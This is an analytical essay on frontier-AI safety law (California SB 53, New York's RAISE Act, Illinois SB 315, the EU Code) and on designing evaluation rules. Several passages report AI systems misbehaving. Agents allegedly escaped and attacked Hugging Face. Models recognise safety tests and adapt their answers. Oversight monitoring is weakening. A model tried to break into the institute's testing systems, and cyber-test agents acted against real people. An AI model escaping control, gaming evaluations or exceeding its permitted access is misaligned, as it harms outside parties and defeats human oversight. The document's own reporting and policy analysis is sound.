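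| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | Made at Seoul, and by Anthropic until February 2026 | None | Proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | Dropped by the states, kept by the EU |
| Test methods | Each company chooses | Same | Same, with rules on access, time and independence | Kept; conditions added by the EU |
| Size of a catastrophe | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | No single figure | Changed |
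| Compute threshold | No fixed figure | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Added |
| Deadlines for reporting incidents | None in common | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | Internal channels at some companies | California and Illinois | Promise not to retaliate, backed by a separate EU directive | Added |
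| Outside checks | Mostly optional | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Added |

### A promise with a fine attached

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. Another subject is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the Act does not name any that it must follow.

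A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The same maximum applies to materially false statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. A company that size would probably worry more about an official finding that it broke its own commitments than about California's fine.

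Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. In an early dispute over wording in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards that were missing, but OpenAI read the framework differently. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI had drafted the text that bound it, unlike the employers who once fought OSHA over what "should" meant in a text that a committee had written.

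### Compute thresholds came from governments

The company frameworks did not give lawmakers a way to decide which companies a law should cover. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CSIS traces that number to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which required developers to tell the government about models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains in state law. The EU settled on 10²⁵, a tenth as much, in negotiations at about the time Biden signed the order. CSIS reports that the negotiators used the American figure as a benchmark.

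A common estimate of training compute (C) multiplies the number of parameters in a model (N) by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data (D), and then by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. The state laws also count later training, such as fine-tuning, so a model can pass their threshold after its original training run.

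In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised new tests each time a model's effective training compute grew fourfold, whatever the absolute amount. A fixed compute threshold suits a law better because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply.

Training compute is still a crude measure of danger. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The EU's AI Office can apply the rules to a model below the compute threshold or exempt one above it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

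Most of the state duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Companies had some influence on this revenue test. Anthropic's 2025 proposal to legislators suggested a similar one, with $100 million as an example, but the states' higher threshold exempts more firms.

Outsiders cannot be sure how many developers the state laws cover, because developers seldom publish their training compute. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and CSIS concluded that the laws would cover only those two companies. The true number is probably higher, since Anthropic, which had no model on the list, has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

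### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
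- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois use the same definition.

Companies had set much higher thresholds than the legal definition does. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses similar figures for the harms it covers. The legal threshold for monetary damage is a hundredth of the companies' figures or less.

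The casualty and damage thresholds changed from one bill to the next. SB 1047 referred to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Later state bills used 100 deaths and $1 billion, according to CSIS. California's legislature then cut the 100 deaths to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and the other two states followed.

The lower figures change less than they seem to, because they determine only which risks a framework has to address. The company still decides how much risk to accept. A developer could explain how it handles an accident that might kill 60 people and still reserve its strictest safeguards for one that might kill thousands.

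The EU Code requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in its first framework but removed it in April 2025. Three months later, the Code required all signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the closely related risk of harmful manipulation.

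### Thresholds and tests left to developers

None of the three states sets a capability threshold or specifies a test, so developers choose what to measure and what result would count as dangerous. They must describe how they define their thresholds and, when they release a model, summarise their risk assessments and the results. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law specifies how much testing is enough.

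Regulators of flammable waste and tampons could adopt a test that industry already shared, then debate what result should count as a pass. AI developers had no such shared test, and Anthropic (2026) found even its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because its evaluations could not always show whether a model had crossed one.

The EU Code also lets developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, but it requires more explanation. Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The signatory may sell the model only if it has judged those risks acceptable, which preserves a version of the Seoul promise.

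The Code says more about the conditions of testing than about the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises what evaluators should get:

- **Access.** This may include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. A public model that refuses to discuss weapons may still have the knowledge, so testing only that version could underestimate what it could do if someone removed the refusals.
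- **Time.** The Code recommends at least 20 business days before release, or four working weeks.
- **Information and resources.** Evaluators may need earlier test results and details of the training data, as well as enough staff and computing power.

Developers should also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones. They can skip this if the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The first exception weakens his principle because the developer initially judges whether the two models are similar.

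OSHA made a similar choice for chemical plants, accepting any suitable method of hazard analysis but setting rules for the team that carried it out.

### What legislators added

#### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. All three states require a report within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code's deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

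The states set strict deadlines for reporting incidents but define an incident narrowly. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if either the harm was on the scale of the catastrophes the law describes, or the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is much more likely to cover such a case.

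#### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois bar developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. In California, a large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Anthropic already had a process for employees to report breaches of its own policy, so its staff mainly gain protection when they report outside the company. An early version of the RAISE Act also protected whistleblowers, but the final version does not.

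#### Audits in Illinois

Only Illinois requires an outside audit, though California and New York came close. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose that date to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

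From 2028, each large developer covered by SB 315 must hire an independent auditor every year. The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site or take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

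The auditor has to say whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. A developer that ran a poor test as its framework prescribed could therefore get a clean audit report. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where the profession had decades to write its standards.

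Such an audit can still reveal that a company is ignoring its own promises, which outsiders are unlikely to detect. It would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where a watchdog had to rely on public documents.

### Whether a firm can rewrite its promises

Defenders of these laws see disclosure as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, starts from the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to publish evidence about the results. Officials can check the claims and use what they learn to write better rules later.

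Critics object that SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it, with freedom to change the plan as needed.

Actual revisions mostly support the critics. The version history that Anthropic (2026) publishes is unusually detailed, and several changes in it loosened a commitment:

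- In October 2024 the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said that the longer interval would avoid rushed work.
- In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard.
- In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

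Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help from governments or competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds published risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review, and safety goals that the company calls public but not "hard commitments".

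One executive put it more bluntly, telling Semafor that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. OpenAI had already allowed for a similar retreat in its April 2025 framework, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

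SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and it did not prevent this. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore apparently release a model under new terms before the public has seen them.

The pledge may not have been binding under SB 53 in any case. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Having separate documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable one. If other developers do the same, the law will bind them only to their more cautious commitments.

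When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said the law would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Anthropic made the February rewrite openly, publishing its reasons the same day, and legislators learned that a leading developer thought some safeguards were out of reach for any one company. The defenders hope for this kind of evidence, but SB 53 deserves only part of the credit because Anthropic was logging and explaining its revisions before the law existed.

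### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

In the most prominent state case against a frontier developer, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

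California's Attorney General announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. He sued OpenAI on 16 November and also accused it of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court has yet to decide these allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state can base an unfair-competition claim on the breach of another statute, so it may still rely on SB 53. But the older laws allow a court to order a company to change how it works, a remedy SB 53 does not provide for breaches of a framework. New York's Attorney General will be able to seek such an order under the RAISE Act.

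The other regimes have had less time to produce cases. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI but has not displaced these laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a task force to bring lawsuits and threatened to withhold some federal funding.

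An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules. New York finished its law the same month, and Illinois passed one that summer. California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November. At the federal level, developers have so far faced mainly voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord of September 2026.

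Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also wants a national law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, which would require regular risk reports as well as a published framework. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers comply with those instead.

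## What the record implies for AI evaluation rules

The state AI laws and the EU Code let developers choose their own evaluations, the tests and studies that estimate what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies, standards bodies and legislators are now working on more specific rules, but so far they have put more effort into who should check developers than into how to measure models.

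### What governments and companies are drafting

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check the controls, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three.

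*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. Each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against. No date has been set for finishing the work.

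The accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress does so, it will start with a text that consists almost entirely of management duties, the part of a voluntary standard that OSHA and FDA found easiest to adopt.

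Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the industry set one up.

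FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. Without a similar statute, a private AI body would be more like the trade association behind Responsible Care, whose members faced little penalty for failing to meet its standards.

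The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to bring outside evaluators into their development work. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme. Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump still opposes legislation.

European standards bodies are further along but are mostly working on a different problem. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by April 2025 to support the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first draft to reach public comment did so in October 2025 and covered quality management. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties because the standards were late. Developers of the largest general-purpose models will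 have to rely on the Code of Practice for longer.

An evaluation rule needs at least five parts: a threshold for who must test, a test procedure, a pass mark, a definition of the harm, and someone to check the work. The older fields offer better guidance on some of these than others.

### Who must test: compute thresholds and cheaper training

OSHA applied its chemical-plant rule to any process holding 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas because an inspector could check a quantity more easily than a forecast of the worst accident. The compute thresholds in AI laws have the same advantage. But 10,000 pounds of propane is as dangerous now as it was in 1992, while each year developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

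Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. President Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If a certain level of ability took exactly that much compute then, the amount needed t months later, with a halving time of h months, is:

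C = 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h)

December 2026 is 38 months after the order, which gives these results:

| Halving time | Reduction since October 2023 | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 194-fold | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months | 6.6-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

On the central estimate, a developer could now reach the same ability with less than half the compute that triggers the EU's rules and less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers the states' rules. The model would still be above the EU's threshold only at the slowest rate. These figures extend a trend three years beyond the data, and the real rate since 2023 may have been quite different.

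This matters more for smaller developers than for the largest ones, whose newest models will probably stay above 10²⁶ operations because those developers keep spending more. Suppose a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today can give serious help with a biological weapon. With an eight-month halving time, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10²⁶ operations by early 2029. That developer might then have no obligations under the state laws, even though the danger would be the same.

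A threshold that fell automatically would create the opposite problem by covering many small developers whose models have no unusual capabilities. It seems better to use compute only to decide who must run and report basic tests, and to base the more expensive duties on the results. An agency would still need the power to change the threshold, which the EU has and California's Department of Technology lacks.

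### How to test: models that recognise an evaluation

The rules on flash points and tampon absorbency suggest that governments can adopt a test in great detail once an industry shares it. These rules specify the size of the flame in the flash point test and the temperature of the water in the absorbency test. An AI rule could similarly specify which tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets and how hard testers must try to bring out its full ability.

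However, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a liquid ignites at the same temperature whether or not anyone is measuring it. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model might notice, for example, that a supposed company's files contain no correspondence older than a week. It may then give the answers that evaluators expect, so its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

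Car emissions are a closer comparison than solvents. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and turn their pollution controls fully on only during it. European regulators later added tests on public roads. Engineers planned that deception, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Both problems have a similar remedy, which is to observe the product in ordinary use as well as in tests.

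Monitoring may be becoming a less effective safeguard for AI. Developers often have one model review another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Regulators therefore cannot assume that monitoring will catch whatever a test misses.

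Models also cheat in evaluations. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to detect attempts and treats its counts as minimums, since the monitor can miss some. In one cyber test that a setup mistake had made impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, setting off a security alert. A rule that required only a final score would leave out behaviour like this, so developers should have to keep and examine the full record of each run.

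An evaluation can also harm people outside the laboratory. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents in another cyber test had taken sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. The Setaflash tester limits the danger by using only 2 millilitres of liquid. AI test procedures need containment rules too, but it is harder to know in advance how much containment is enough.

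AI evaluators could directly copy older practice in reporting precision. For flash point tests, ASTM states how far two competent laboratories' results may differ, so a buyer or regulator can tell a real difference from noise. Developers could report how much a model's score changes between runs and have another laboratory repeat the most important tests.

### A careful trial that aged quickly

Even a well-run evaluation may be out of date by the time it influences a rule. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, one group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted practical tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic code.

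In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a large effect on this measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a large benefit, no effect and some reduction in success.

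The trial is better evidence about real-world danger than a written biology quiz because participants had to do the laboratory work by hand. But it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by December 2026 developers had released several newer generations. Users had also had more time to learn how to get useful help from AI. The result was sound, but a regulator could not use it to clear a model released today.

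An AI evaluation result applies to one version of a model with particular tools and users, unlike the flash point of acetone, which a reference book can list for decades. A rule should therefore say how long a result remains valid and which changes require a new test. It should probably also combine fast automated tests, which a company can run before every release, and slower, occasional trials with people, which can show whether the automated scores still predict anything that matters.

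### Setting a pass mark before agreeing on the measure

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

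Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability (p) to each token that actually comes next. For a passage of N tokens:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

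Perplexity depends on how a developer splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 2⁻⁶⁰. One divides the passage into 30 tokens and scores 2^(60/30), or 4. The other divides it into 20 longer tokens and scores 2^(60/20), or 8. They predicted the passage equally well, but the second has twice the perplexity. Testers can avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on the text and make sure no developer had trained on it.

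On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In this training, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it more useful without making it better at predicting text.

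Earlier research supports Kaplan's point about capability. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, although they were far worse than people at most work. A limit based on how far AI outperforms people on perplexity would have treated these models as superhuman. Gaming is also a serious concern because developers would want their models to look less capable than they are. A company could make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while leaving its programming skill intact.

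Testers can calculate perplexity with little compute and on newly written text, and it can distinguish between models even after they all score nearly 100% on an ordinary exam. It might still work as one measure among several. Epoch AI's estimate of falling compute needs also relied on text prediction, so if Kaplan is right, the estimate may leave out much of the progress since 2023.

In 1980, EPA already had an accepted flash-point test and argued with industry mainly about where to set the limit. OpenAI has proposed the kind of limit it wants before developers agree on what to measure. OSHA faced a similar choice in 1992 and dropped API's hazard index, partly because few chemicals had the toxicity figures the formula needed. The pass marks for flammable waste and tampons have lasted for decades, so legislators have good reason not to put a perplexity limit into law yet. Companies could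 try one voluntarily and publish how it performs.

### Connecting a test result to harm

A pass mark is easier to justify when regulators know how often products on either side of it hurt people. EPA could point to records of fires that had started with materials above 100 °F. For AI, the state laws define catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses, but an evaluation measures something like the share of hacking tasks a model completed. Nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to convert that score into an estimate of deaths or losses.

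Incidents that cause little harm can partly fill the gap by showing which test results tend to come before trouble in real use, as fire records did for flash points. The White House task force has told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). For this purpose, the reports should include near misses, many of which fall outside the states' narrow definitions of an incident.

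In the accord, the companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This covers much more than a rule with a threshold of 50 casualties. But the word "unintended" could lead to the kind of argument that OSHA had over "should". In the British incident, the testers had intended the agents to use the internet but not to act against real people. A clearer rule would depend on whether the system's owner had given permission, which an auditor can check without working out what the developer intended.

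### Who checks the developer

Outside checks can take several forms. The accord relies on auditors that each company hires. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants teams inside each developer with "employee-like access", while Musk has suggested that competitors, including leading Chinese companies, test one another's models. Governments can also test models, as Britain's does.

Each choice has a weakness familiar from other industries. An auditor depends on the client's fees, and an evaluator who works inside a company for years may come to see things as its staff do. Competitors have the expertise but could use a test to learn secrets or delay a rival's product. A government institute avoids these conflicts but may struggle to match the industry's salaries and computing power.

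The history of Responsible Care suggests that outside certification achieves little when the auditors have no performance standard to apply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need agreed measurements, ways to tell the right people about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix what the testers find. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". The American nuclear industry's programme worked better partly because a regulator could shut a plant down.

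Financial auditing is a less useful model for AI auditing than their shared vocabulary suggests. Financial auditors compare past transactions with rules that accountants developed over decades, while AI auditors have to judge what a model might do in future, using methods that even its developer may not trust. For now, AI auditors can reliably check whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and reported the results accurately. A rule could require those checks today and add an opinion on safety once the profession has standards for giving one.

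### Drafting choices

Legislators can limit the damage from an immature test by the way they write the rule. The table compares five choices.

| Choice | Earlier experience | What it offers an AI rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated annex of test methods | New editions of ASTM's toy standard take effect unless CPSC objects | Tests can change without a new statute | A busy regulator may let a weaker test through |
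| Expiry date | Congress set none for the interim audit standards, and many remain in force | Someone has to review each test | Developers may have no test to follow if the review is late |
| Recorded exceptions | OSHA dropped ACGIH's exception from its mixture rule | Testers can skip a test that does not fit, if they write down why | Firms may turn exceptions into a routine |
| Published methods | Readers often had to pay to see standards that were law | Outsiders can repeat and criticise a test | Developers may train models on the questions |
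| Government override | The SEC can reject an FASB standard but rarely does | A regulator can act when a test is plainly wrong | Politicians may use it to help or punish a company |

Some of these choices work best together. A legislature could put the duty to test and the definition of harm in the statute, and list accepted methods in an annex that lapses after 18 months unless the regulator renews it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls nearly fivefold in 18 months. To avoid a gap, the legislature could let the regulator extend an old annex once, for perhaps six months, if it publishes its reasons.

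Publishing a test needs more care in AI than in chemistry. Knowing how a flash-point tester works does not help anyone change a waste's flash point, but a developer who has the questions in an AI test can train a model to answer them, and the model may later recognise them. Exam boards publish the syllabus and old papers but not the next paper. An AI regulator could likewise publish the procedure, the scoring rules and retired questions.

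The American government has kept much more than the questions secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and would share the details only with a select group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers objected. By contrast, people could buy a copy of ASTM's toy standard. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests that involve weapons, but outsiders cannot judge an unpublished framework, and companies excluded from the group cannot prepare for it.

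The same framework shows why the law should spell out any power to override a test result. It gave officials early access to models but no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet in June 2026, the same month the order set up the framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes. Officials who lack a suitable power may use one that Congress wrote for something else. A statute could instead state the grounds for blocking a model, require written reasons and give the company a quick appeal.

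### The case for waiting

There is a serious argument for leaving tests and pass marks voluntary for now. A rule written in 2023 might well have relied on exams that models have since mastered. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in a House task force's AI report, which was less than two years old. Binding rules also last longer than lawmakers expect, and the companies that already lead the market are best placed to shape an early test.

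Advocates of self-regulation see the accord as a way to learn without these risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for example, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Companies can drop a bad voluntary test in a week. EPA's experience with oxidisers also supports patience, since the agency was right to reject a test whose results nobody could reproduce.

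But waiting can become permanent too. EPA's definition of an ignitable solid still has no test after more than forty years. Waiting can also end suddenly after a disaster, when a regulator may have to adopt whatever text is available, as the PCAOB did with the audit profession's standards.

The argument for waiting is also much stronger for specific test limits than for duties to keep test records, report incidents and give evaluators proper access. A perplexity limit could be obsolete within a year, but these duties would stay useful however the tests changed, and they would produce the evidence needed to choose better tests. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* similarly argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation as it puts SB 53 into practice.

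If Congress does wait, it could set a date for judging whether the accord has worked. When the British government proposed to replace its voluntary code for connected devices with a law, it had no good figures on how firms had responded to the code. To avoid the same problem, Congress could ask the six companies now for baseline figures on how many serious problems their internal teams have found, how many they have fixed, and how long the fixes took. It could ask again a year later and read the answers alongside the auditors' reports.
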